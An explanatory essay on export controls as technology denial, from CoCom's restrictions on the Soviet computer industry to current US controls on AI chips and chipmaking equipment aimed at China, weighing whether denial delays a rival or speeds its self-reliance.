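# Technology denial and rival self-reliance, from CoCom to AI chip controls

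## What technology denial is and how it came to cover AI chips

Technology denial is the refusal by one state, or a group of states, to let a rival buy, rent or learn a technology. Britain, for example, restricted the emigration of skilled artisans until 1824 and the export of much textile machinery until 1843. The modern American version dates from 1949, when the United States and its allies began to limit what their companies could sell to communist countries. China is now the main target, and since October 2022 US officials have concentrated on the chips used to train and run AI models and the machines that make them.

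Rivals usually respond to denial by pursuing self-reliance, which here means a country's ability to make a technology without inputs that a rival can cut off. A country can have a large industry without being self-reliant. *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, reports that SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), had record revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025. But its most advanced production lines depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands, so a government order can cut off its supply of machines, spare parts and repairs.

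### Aims and tools

Governments withhold technology for different reasons, and a control can serve one while failing another. Often the aim is to delay a rival that may eventually develop the technology anyway, so that the denying state stays some years ahead. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, defended controls on chipmaking equipment in these terms in June 2026, telling senators that America's lead "has to be sustained", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

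A second aim is to degrade what the rival can do now. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, list three goals for the October 2022 chip controls in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. One was to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips. US officials also wanted to stop China from making its own high-end chips, by blocking Western design software and equipment, and from making its own chipmaking equipment, by blocking Western components. So they set out to prevent self-reliance, and if the controls have brought it forward, the controls have failed by their own standard, whatever they did to Chinese AI companies.

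Governments can also use denial as punishment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most export controls on civilian goods. In November 2026 it warned that it might blacklist foreign firms that help others evade the chip rules and restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

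The last aim is to bargain. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to China after a summit with Xi Jinping, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a copy of a Reuters report, describes a special licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing. Bargaining is hard to combine with the aim of delay. A government can bargain with a control only while it is able to lift it, but a control it may lift at the next summit is a poor way to hold a rival back for a decade.

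Governments deny technology through legal tools, most of which require the seller to get a licence. How restrictive this requirement is depends on the policy for reviewing applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, while under case-by-case review they weigh each sale.

A control list sorts goods by what they can do. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. Since October 2023, the main threshold has been 4,800. Nvidia's H200 scores nearly 16,000, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fall under the threshold, scores about 2,400.

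The Entity List restricts exports according to the buyer. It names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence, even if the goods are not advanced.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. If a foundry in Taiwan uses American machines or software to make a chip, the rule can require it to get a licence from BIS before selling the chip to a restricted customer, even though the chip has never been in the United States. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so controls on exports from American soil alone would not cover them.

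End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. An exporter that can send a chip to a European university without a licence may need one if it knows the chip will go into a weapons laboratory, or into a data centre that rents computing power to Chinese companies.

These tools overlap. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 an exporter needed a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any of about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

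### How an AI chip is made and where the chokepoints lie

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an AI chip with specialist software, laying out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. They send the finished layout to a foundry, because Nvidia has no chip factory of its own.

The foundry builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, lay down films of metal or insulator, and check for defects. A wafer goes through dozens of these rounds and can spend three months in the factory.

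Lithography largely decides how fine the circuits can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at 193 nanometres in the best of them. Newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, and can print in one exposure a layer that would need several with DUV. A foundry without EUV can still make quite fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes machine time and can misalign the patterns. This tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Companies label each generation of manufacturing, or node, in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. SMIC has reached the 7-nanometre class, which DW compares with chips that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC released in 2018.

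Running an AI model means reading billions of stored numbers over and over, so a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. AI chips therefore need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically. In the final step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Packaging can also make up for some weakness in the processors. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, was reported to be putting two Ascend 910 processor dies into one package to make its 910C, according to CSIS.

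A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that they can halt production for everyone downstream. AI chip manufacturing has several chokepoints, and no single country holds them all.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) |
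| EUV lithography | ASML, the only commercial supplier | Netherlands |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Advanced foundry work | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind it | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

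EUV lithography is the narrowest point in the chip supply chain, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China. The United States does not make these machines, but it has some leverage because their light source comes from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. Otherwise, Washington needs its allies' agreement or the foreign direct product rule, and it has used both.

Governments can also police some steps more easily than others. Chipmaking machines are heavy, sell in small numbers, and need the maker's engineers to install and maintain them. Chips are produced by the million and can be carried in a suitcase, and design software can cross a border over the internet. CSIS therefore concludes that equipment controls are more likely to work than chip controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since conceded that smuggling occurs, telling the Senate Banking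 Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### A chronology of the controls

- 1949–1994: Western states limited technology sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom.
- March 1999: Commercial satellites came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for items that the government treats as weapons, after Congress had ordered the change the previous autumn.
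- May 2019: The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List.
- May and August 2020: BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, so that TSMC and other foreign foundries could no longer use US tools to make its chips without a licence.
- October 2022: BIS required licences for the sale to China of advanced AI chips, of computers containing them, and of the equipment to make advanced chips.
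- October 2023: BIS widened the chip rules to close what it called loopholes, as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, including the one through which Nvidia had sold China versions of its best chips with slower connections between them.
- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and, in a separate rule published alongside, added Chinese firms to the Entity List.
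- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers and would also have covered the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training).
- May 2025: Two days before most of that rule's requirements were due to start, BIS said that it would not enforce them, and on the same day it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
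- April–July 2025: The Trump administration told Nvidia in April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales, and in July it reversed itself and promised the licences.
- December 2025–January 2026: Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and BIS moved that chip and its nearest equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, a change it made in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
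- November 2026: BIS required a licence for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power by remote access, and it formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS has expanded its controls since 2022 "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls were clearly loosened twice in 2025 and early 2026. The November 2026 rule addresses a gap that had existed for some years. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, because BIS had not expressly applied its October 2023 wording to rented computing, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. China's commerce ministry responded to the new rule by threatening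 countermeasures, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

Congress may soon go further. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over tighter limits on chipmaking tools and then impose them on foreign toolmakers. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. None was law at that point, though Congress has passed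 a defence bill every year for half a century.

### The two questions

The dispute behind the new bills is older than they are. Huang told lawmakers in written remarks on 1 December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had argued the opposite in January. "They are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another," he wrote of the Chinese, and he thought selling them chips only gives them a boost while they do it. The Korea Times, which reports both positions, notes that Nvidia has a financial interest in the Chinese market. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

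Both men expect China to go on building chips. They disagree about what would have happened without the controls, and much of the evidence each side cites does not bear on that. Chinese chip output has grown since 2022, but Beijing had set the goal of self-reliance years earlier, in its Made in China 2025 plan, and some of the growth would have come anyway. The first question is therefore whether denial makes a rival self-reliant sooner than it would otherwise have been. Even if it does, it may still have held the rival back, because a country can fall further behind the best chips in the world while learning to make more of what it uses at home.

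Some proposals for international limits on AI would withhold chips from states that refuse to join or that cheat. This threat works only if the target still needs to buy chips. Verifying compliance also partly depends on that, because a country that imports its chips leaves sales and shipping records abroad that inspectors can check, while a country that makes its own may not. DW reports that the consultancy ICIS sees two separate AI ecosystems as one of three possible outcomes of the chip race, and expects it if trade and geopolitical tensions escalate. An agreement that relied on withholding chips could push excluded states towards that outcome and leave outsiders with no agreed way to inspect their factories and data centres.

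## Why denial might hold a rival back or push it to build its own

Denial takes away something a rival was using and gives it a reason to make its own. Most people in the American argument over chips accept both effects. They disagree about which is larger and over how many years, and they hold broadly three positions. Supporters of the delay view think controls set the rival back by years, and that it would have pursued self-reliance anyway. Supporters of the backfire view think a ban gives the rival's own producers customers, profits and state money they would otherwise have lacked. Supporters of managed dependence would keep selling chips a little behind the best, so that the rival's engineers keep building on foreign products.

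### Hubs, and why leverage may wear out

All of them assume that the United States has something worth withholding. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explained how a country comes to have such a thing in the article that popularised the phrase "weaponized interdependence", starting with how networks grow. Banks that need a messaging service for payments usually join the one other banks already use. The busiest service can also operate at lower cost than its competitors. Most traffic therefore ends up passing through a few hubs, and a customer gains little by leaving unless the others leave too.

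A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect information on everyone who passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use also requires suitable laws and agencies. Washington and its allies had the means to shut adversaries out of financial messaging, but Washington had no law to make American internet companies do the same, so online it could only collect information. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no single government can close the trade. Edward Fishman, a former State Department official writing in Foreign Affairs, argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. By his figures, Nvidia has one in AI chips, with more than 85% of the market.

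Farrell and Newman argue that using this kind of power weakens it. Customers stay with a hub only while staying is better for them than leaving, and each time a government uses a hub to coerce another country, others have to consider the risk that they will be next. Farrell and Newman thought this had already begun in chips, because Washington's initial decision in 2018 to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, appeared to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. They expected faster change if America's allies began to leave, because allies control hubs of their own or could build them.

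This part of their argument has less evidence behind it than the rest. Their case studies cover bank messaging and the internet, and they don't predict precisely what targeted countries will do or how long a chokepoint lasts once a government starts using it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, goes further, saying that weaponizing a market position inevitably weakens it. It also observes that the debate over chips has moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay its catching up.

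### Delay

Supporters of the delay view argue first that China's push for self-reliance predates the controls. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published Made in China 2025 the following year, while American controls on semiconductors took shape only after 2019, according to *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen, who runs an AI research centre at CSIS, traces the goal to a 2006 science plan. He also cites the technical roadmap to Made in China 2025, which called for half of the equipment for the 90-to-32-nanometre nodes to be Chinese before 2020. Chinese companies were to produce immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

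If Beijing had already decided to replace foreign chips and machines, Washington loses little by refusing to sell them and can make the replacement slower and more expensive. FDD argues that Chinese developers without the best foreign chips need more chips, more electricity and larger data centres to do the same work. Chinese factories still cannot reliably make the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory that would close the gap. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*, which criticises the idea of targeting chipmaking machinery in particular, says the idea seems to go back to 2020 articles by Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan, then at Georgetown University.

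Delaying a rival is useful only if someone uses the extra time. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who described himself as undecided on chip sales, gave Huang an example in April 2026. Anthropic had just held back a model, Mythos Preview, that it said had found serious security holes in every major operating system, and was giving American companies time to fix them. Patel argued that Chinese developers with more computing power might have built such a model first and released it without a similar pause.

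Allen supports the delay view with a thought experiment about nuclear submarines. If the United States offered to sell them freely, he argues, China would buy them, copy them and go on subsidising its own shipyards, because its leaders would never expect the offer to last. He thinks they see chipmaking tools the same way. The comparison is persuasive about Beijing's intentions, but less so about how quickly China would become self-reliant. Submarines have a single buyer, the navy, which can favour domestic suppliers at any price, whereas the chip industry has thousands of buyers, many of which will choose a good foreign product over a weaker domestic one if they can get it.

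Allen finds that controls have helped Chinese firms at some times and hindered them at others. He suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed Chinese companies but left them free to buy American components and hire American experts. From 2022, Washington restricted those as well. He concludes that partial controls are a poor choice because they provoke most of the Chinese investment that critics fear but achieve little of the intended delay.

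### Backfire

Economists have a general theory of why a shortage might spur invention. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Around 2000, Daron Acemoglu developed a formal theory of directed technical change, in which researchers work where the reward is greatest. In his model, the reward for improving an input depends on its price and on how much of it people use. These usually work in opposite directions, since a plentiful input tends to be cheap. A ban on foreign chips increases the reward for improving the rival's own chips, because domestic makers can charge more and sell more once the better product is gone. It also rewards AI developers for needing less computing power. Huang told Patel that Chinese researchers come up with "extremely smart algorithms" partly because they are short of computing power.

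The theory is about the direction of research, and a larger reward does not guarantee success. Denial can also take away things researchers need, such as a foreign machine to learn on or a supplier's engineers, so success can become harder to achieve even as the reward for it rises. That is why CSIS separates China's desire for its own chip equipment, which the controls clearly strengthened, from its ability to make it.

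Huawei is the standard example of backfire. *Backfire* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with corporate supporters, covers its case at length. When the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, about a third of the company's spending went to American suppliers. Huawei filled most of the gap with its own products or those of other Chinese firms. It also relied on Chinese customers, whose share of its revenue rose from 59% in 2019 to 71% in 2024. China's central government and the city of Shenzhen gave it about $30 billion to acquire two chip plants and build at least three more. From 2019 to 2023, Huawei spent an average of 20% of its revenue on research and development, a higher share than any competitor ITIF examined except Intel. ITIF estimates that American suppliers lost $33 billion or more in sales between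 2021 and 2024. The estimate depends partly on ITIF's assumption that they kept 15% of Huawei's spending, because the US government does not publish the licences it granted.

Some of ITIF's other figures fit the delay view nearly as well. Huawei's share of world smartphone shipments fell from about 20% in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered to only 4% by the end of 2024. Its research spending more than tripled between 2013 and 2020, before the controls took full effect, and grew more slowly afterwards. Research also rose as a share of revenue, but some of that rise must come from revenue falling after its 2020 peak. And Huawei had begun preparing for a cut-off back in 2012, after a US House committee published a hostile report on the company. ITIF concludes that Washington might have been able to cripple Huawei in the late 2000s or early 2010s, but that by 2019 it was too late. On that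 reading, denial can work against a rival that is still weak, and the dispute is partly about timing.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis concedes that export controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and less capable, but he argues from older cases that the gain is not worth the damage to American industry. American firms were losing ground to foreign ones until Washington stopped restricting exports of encryption software in 1999. Washington refused to sell Turkey armed drones, and Turkey built a drone industry that now competes with America's. In the 1990s it tried to keep fast processors from China with a performance threshold, but buyers could combine slower chips, and processors improved so quickly that the threshold kept going out of date. Lewis chose cases in which he thinks the policy failed, though he mentions military jet engines, where the United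 States protected the know-how, as a success. It is also far easier to develop drones or encryption software from scratch than to build a leading-edge chip factory.

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, gives a reason why even mild or brief controls might backfire. A company planning a data centre for the next decade cannot rely on a supplier that the next administration may cut off, so it has reason to pay for a worse chip that will still be on sale. Castro, ITIF's president, accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use weaker technology, but he expects a stronger competitor in the end.

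Critics add that lost sales leave American chipmakers with less to spend on research. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, models a complete break with China, which has not happened, and estimates that it would cost US firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation, based on an examination of 30 leading American and allied chip companies. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, defenders of the controls argue that what matters is how American firms stand relative to their competitors, so they want the controls to block other countries' suppliers too.

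### Managed dependence

Huang thinks American AI chips are still better than Chinese ones and wants to keep Chinese programmers using them. About half of the world's AI developers are in China, he told Patel, and a computing platform is hard to leave once people have written their software for it. He cited x86 and ARM, the processor designs that run most personal computers and phones. He would give American laboratories first access to Nvidia's newest chips and compete in China with the rest. If Nvidia stays out, he argues, Chinese chipmakers gain the scale to build their own ecosystem. Chinese developers also publish many of their models for anyone to download, so users in other countries could end up with models that run best on Chinese hardware.

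Patel objected that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in, and that Chinese carmakers and phone makers had still thrived. Huang replied that programmers cannot switch platforms as easily as drivers can switch car brands. But as Patel pointed out, American laboratories already run their models on several companies' chips, so the lock-in is incomplete even in the United States. He also asked how Nvidia could claim both that it would beat Huawei in an open contest and that China would manage just as well without Nvidia. Huang answered that buyers with no better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Huawei's sales rise when Nvidia is absent, but it does not resolve Patel's worry, because if Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips for being better, those chips give them more computing power than they would otherwise have.

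Huang talks mostly about winning a market. Some people would also sell to China because its dependence would give Washington something to threaten it with later. Farrell and Newman's argument counts most against this strategic case. A threat loses its force if Washington never carries it out, but carrying it out pushes China to find alternatives. Selling slightly older chips might preserve the leverage for one serious crisis, but the leverage seems unlikely to survive routine use in trade talks.

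Managed dependence also requires Beijing's cooperation. FDD argues that China's leaders would take the chips, study them and keep developing their own, and notes that state media warned against relying on the H20 even after Trump had allowed its sale. Castro, who opposes the controls, agrees that Chinese agencies have often resisted a return to American suppliers when Washington eased the rules. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Managed dependence may have been easier to arrange before 2018, when Beijing had less reason to fear a cut-off.

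### A worked illustration

To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a country needs 100 units of AI chips a year and makes 10 itself. Under denial, it gets no foreign chips, and its captive market and state subsidies let domestic output grow by 60% a year. With trade, it imports the rest of what it needs, and domestic output grows by 20% a year.

| Year | Output under denial | Shortfall under denial | Output with trade |
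|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 84.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 74.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 104.9 | 0 | 24.9 |

The denied country can meet its own demand in year 5, after going without about 252 units, or two and a half years of demand. The trading country has no shortage, but it still imports three-quarters of its chips in year 5, so the supplier keeps most of its leverage. At 20% growth, the trading country would not meet its own demand until year 13.

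Someone who thinks the next four years will settle the AI contest will favour denial because of the 252 units, but someone more concerned with the 2030s will notice that the supplier has lost its customer and its leverage eight years early.

Both rely on the 20% growth rate with trade, which nobody can observe. If the state was already spending heavily on chips and domestic output would have grown by 50% a year with trade, the country would have met its own demand in year 6 anyway. Denial would then have brought that forward by one year while causing the same shortfall. The 60% growth rate under denial is also open to question. If the supplier also withholds the machines for making chips, growth under denial might be only 15%, and output in year 5 would be about 20 units, less than with trade.

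If demand instead doubles every year, it reaches 3,200 units in year 5, while the denied country still makes 105. Its output has grown tenfold but meets only about 3% of its demand, down from 10% at the start. To gain ground, it would have to more than double its output every year. A supporter of the backfire view could fairly object that the example holds output growth at 60%, when such a fast-growing market would attract more investment than a flat one. The example also leaves out smuggling and treats all chips as equally good, which overstates the denied country's progress if its own chips are worse.

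### What would have happened anyway

No one can observe how a country under denial would have developed without it, and the obvious way to estimate this is to compare the years before and after a control. For CSIS, Allen collected the research spending of China's eight largest listed makers of chip equipment. It had grown very quickly since 2015, and its growth rate slowed somewhat after 2021. This is evidence against the idea that the controls simply set off a boom, but it does not show that they slowed anything. Allen offers two possible explanations. The 2022 controls may have cut the firms off from foreign help, or Chinese factories may have been stockpiling foreign machines and so buying fewer domestic ones for a while. The data may also leave out one of the largest Chinese responses, because Huawei's equipment subsidiaries do not publish such figures.

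Another approach is to compare industries. China came to dominate solar cells, and its electric-car makers became formidable, without American export controls on either, so it does not need a ban to build a strong industry. In chips, Bernstein Research expected in 2024 that China would beat its 2015 targets for design and manufacturing but might miss them for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that the difficulty of each technology predicts China's progress better than the controls do. But Washington aims its controls at steps that are hard to copy, since those are the chokepoints, so slow progress in lithography could reflect the difficulty, the controls or both.

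It is also hard to say when denial began. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory-chip maker, started removing American products from its supply chain in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full-time, when no significant US controls applied to the company. Huawei had started years earlier. If fear of a cut-off is enough to start the search for substitutes, the years before the controls are not a clean baseline. A critic can blame American policy for that early work. Allen concludes instead that no change in US policy would now persuade China to stop, so Washington may as well make the effort expensive.

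Better evidence would come from comparing companies that lost a foreign supplier with similar companies that did not, on both their research budgets and the products they later made. Economists have tried this with Chinese company records. If the backfire view is right, the companies that lost their supplier should pull ahead. The delay view would gain support if those companies fell behind and stayed behind, or if China's total computing power remained well below what it could have bought without the controls.

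Researchers could test managed dependence in the other direction by seeing whether buyers return and domestic investment falls after a government lifts a control. Washington came close to creating such a test in 2025 when it let the H20 back into China, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and by then Huawei had been under controls for six years. Researchers can learn from this how a country behaves once it has reason to expect another ban, but not what Chinese companies would have done if Washington had never imposed controls.

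The most direct evidence would be the rival government's own records of what officials planned to fund before a control and what they funded after it. Most of China's records are closed to outsiders, but historians have read some of the Soviet Union's.

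## CoCom and the Soviet computer industry

The Soviet Union finished its first computer in 1951, two years after CoCom began restricting Western sales to it, and the restrictions outlasted the Soviet state. Few rivals have spent so long trying to build a computer industry under export controls. Historians have studied the attempt through Soviet decrees and memoirs. Much of the detail about output and quality comes from CIA analysts, who pieced it together from émigrés, Soviet publications, trade fairs and Western visitors to computer plants.

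### How CoCom decided

CoCom operated without a treaty. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, call it a "gentlemen's agreement", an arrangement that suited governments that preferred not to publicize their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. Its members were the United States, Japan and most of the NATO allies. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17.

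CoCom delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. The lists included computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machines and power-generating equipment. A related body, ChinCom, did the same for China. CoCom worked by consensus, so one government could block a sale or keep an item on the list. Decisions applied to all members at the same time, but each government licensed and policed its own exporters.

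Members could ask for an exception to sell a listed item if they showed that it no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military use. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions ran into the thousands each year, and the United States asked for many of them. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which likely helped them improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. As the United States requested more exceptions, so did the other members.

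CoCom's lists restricted computers by performance, and the limits changed with politics as well as technology. The first Western computer to reach the Soviet Union was a British Elliott 802, in 1959. In 1967 Washington, under pressure from Western Europe, began to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe, according to Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010), a history thesis on the controls of the 1960s. By the 1970s several bloc countries had legally bought small and medium-sized IBM computers. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to restrict even personal computers with ordinary commercial uses. The Pentagon still insisted on this in the 1980s, when, as The Economist pointed out, anybody could buy one in "a thousand different places". Because ordinary computers kept getting faster, a fixed performance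 limit covered more of them over time.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and leaves each of them to decide what to sell.

### From original designs to a copy of IBM's

Soviet engineers were at first close behind the leaders. Their first stored-program computer, the MESM, came two years after Britain's first, when nobody else in continental Europe had built one (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). By the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming, which Goodman attributes largely to Soviet choices. Soviet officials wanted machines for scientific calculation, and they leaned towards analog computers, which represent quantities as voltages or currents. American companies were already selling cash registers and punch-card machines to offices, and they discovered that businesses would buy digital computers to keep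 their records. IBM built more than 14,000 computers of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Over about 15 years, the Soviets built perhaps 3,000 machines across the M-20, which their military used, and its transistorised successor. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

The BESM-6, a scientific computer, went into production in 1965. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in series production. It roughly matched the 3600 from Control Data, an American maker of fast scientific machines, but Control Data had already brought out the much more powerful 6600. Slow memory and unreliable peripherals (the disks, tapes and printers attached to a computer) also limited the BESM-6. Soviet factories had built a little over 150 by 1977.

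Ministries and factories needed a family of compatible machines, in which programs written for a small model would also run on larger ones, so that an enterprise that outgrew its computer could buy a bigger one without rewriting its software. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, appeared at about the same time as IBM's System/360. The Urals were hard to program and poorly suited to record-keeping, and the Soviets probably made no more than 1,000. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

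In December 1967 a Soviet official announced a new family of computers, the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials. Most people called it Ryad, the Russian word for "series". By 1968 Moscow was pressing its East European allies to join in, although Poland and Czechoslovakia had computer programmes of their own. East Germany was already copying IBM and wanted the allies to do so together. The final decision to follow IBM's architecture, the set of instructions and data formats that software relies on, apparently came in 1969, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980).

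The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) reported that some in Moscow thought copying IBM was degrading. The case for copying was that a proven design would save development costs and reach mass production sooner, and that compatible machines could run IBM's huge library of programs. In 1980 the CIA added that avoiding risk had mattered even more than the software, since the design had already succeeded for IBM and for other Western manufacturers that had adapted it.

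Cappiello gives export controls a larger role. She points to a 1967 resolution, passed within months of Washington loosening its export rules for Eastern Europe, in which the Soviet leadership made foreign computers part of its plan to raise production. She argues that the chance to buy Western technology, after years of being refused it, persuaded Moscow to abandon much of its own research and left it dependent on its adversary. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

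Looser controls may have encouraged the Soviet switch to IBM-compatible computers, and the timing fits, but Moscow would probably have switched anyway. In 1966 or 1967, Soviet engineers had already begun work on two computers, the M-2000 and M-3000, that used the System/360's instructions, though these failed because Soviet circuits were inadequate. Goodman argues that the failure of the Ural series and the evident success of IBM's were enough to explain the switch.

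### A Soviet machine for American software

The Soviets copied IBM's instruction set and overall organisation but designed their machines around their own components. East Germany went further, dismantling, measuring and analysing the IBM original's parts and circuits. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that East Germany needed at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to bring its model, the ES-1040, to the prototype stage. An unmodified IBM operating system ran on the ES-1040 without trouble, but an IBM program failed when Hungarian users tried to run it on the smaller ES-1020.

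The software was much easier to get. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, published a great deal, and had legally sold computers with their software to several bloc countries, whose specialists could join its main user group. Goodman concludes that the United States could not effectively deny IBM's programs to the Soviet bloc, and that a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more. The CIA later wrote that Soviet engineers who obtained an American microprocessor would need one to four years to reverse-engineer it, while a novice could copy a program at once.

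The Soviet Union built its own hardware in order to use Western software, so denial did not push it into a separate technology stack, meaning hardware, system software and services built to work together and apart from the West's. By 1984 the Soviet bloc seemed to be using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. Soviet minicomputers were also built to use Western software. The SM-3 and SM-4 could run unmodified programs written for machines from the American company Digital Equipment, and Unix, which came from those machines, was also available.

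Copying IBM had drawbacks. Many IBM programs needed more memory than Soviet machines had, and others suited American institutions and had no use in the Soviet Union. The Soviets also had to wait for IBM's next design before they could begin their own, which is why the CIA expected their lag to grow. Chinese chip designers now face a similar choice between imitating Nvidia's CUDA software and replacing it. Imitation was easier for the Soviets in one respect, because IBM's programs and manuals were widely available and no rule stopped foreign companies from building compatible machines.

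### Purchases, thefts and refusals

The Soviet Union and East Germany secretly obtained IBM System/360 computers in the late 1960s. According to Time magazine, KGB agents evidently took one from West Germany. The CIA concluded that IBM's technical documents, both published and proprietary, helped the Ryad designers more than the computers themselves did. Inspecting a machine also did little to help a factory make thousands of them.

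Production equipment was more valuable. By 1977 the Soviets had acquired, some legally and some in breach of CoCom's rules, whole plants for printed-circuit boards and machinery for most of the steps in making integrated circuits. Illegally obtained presses and test machines let them make better memory cores, the tiny magnetic rings that stored data, and so give new Ryad models more memory after 1974. This is one of the few cases where the records link a particular evasion to a particular improvement. It suggests that the controls held back production wherever they worked.

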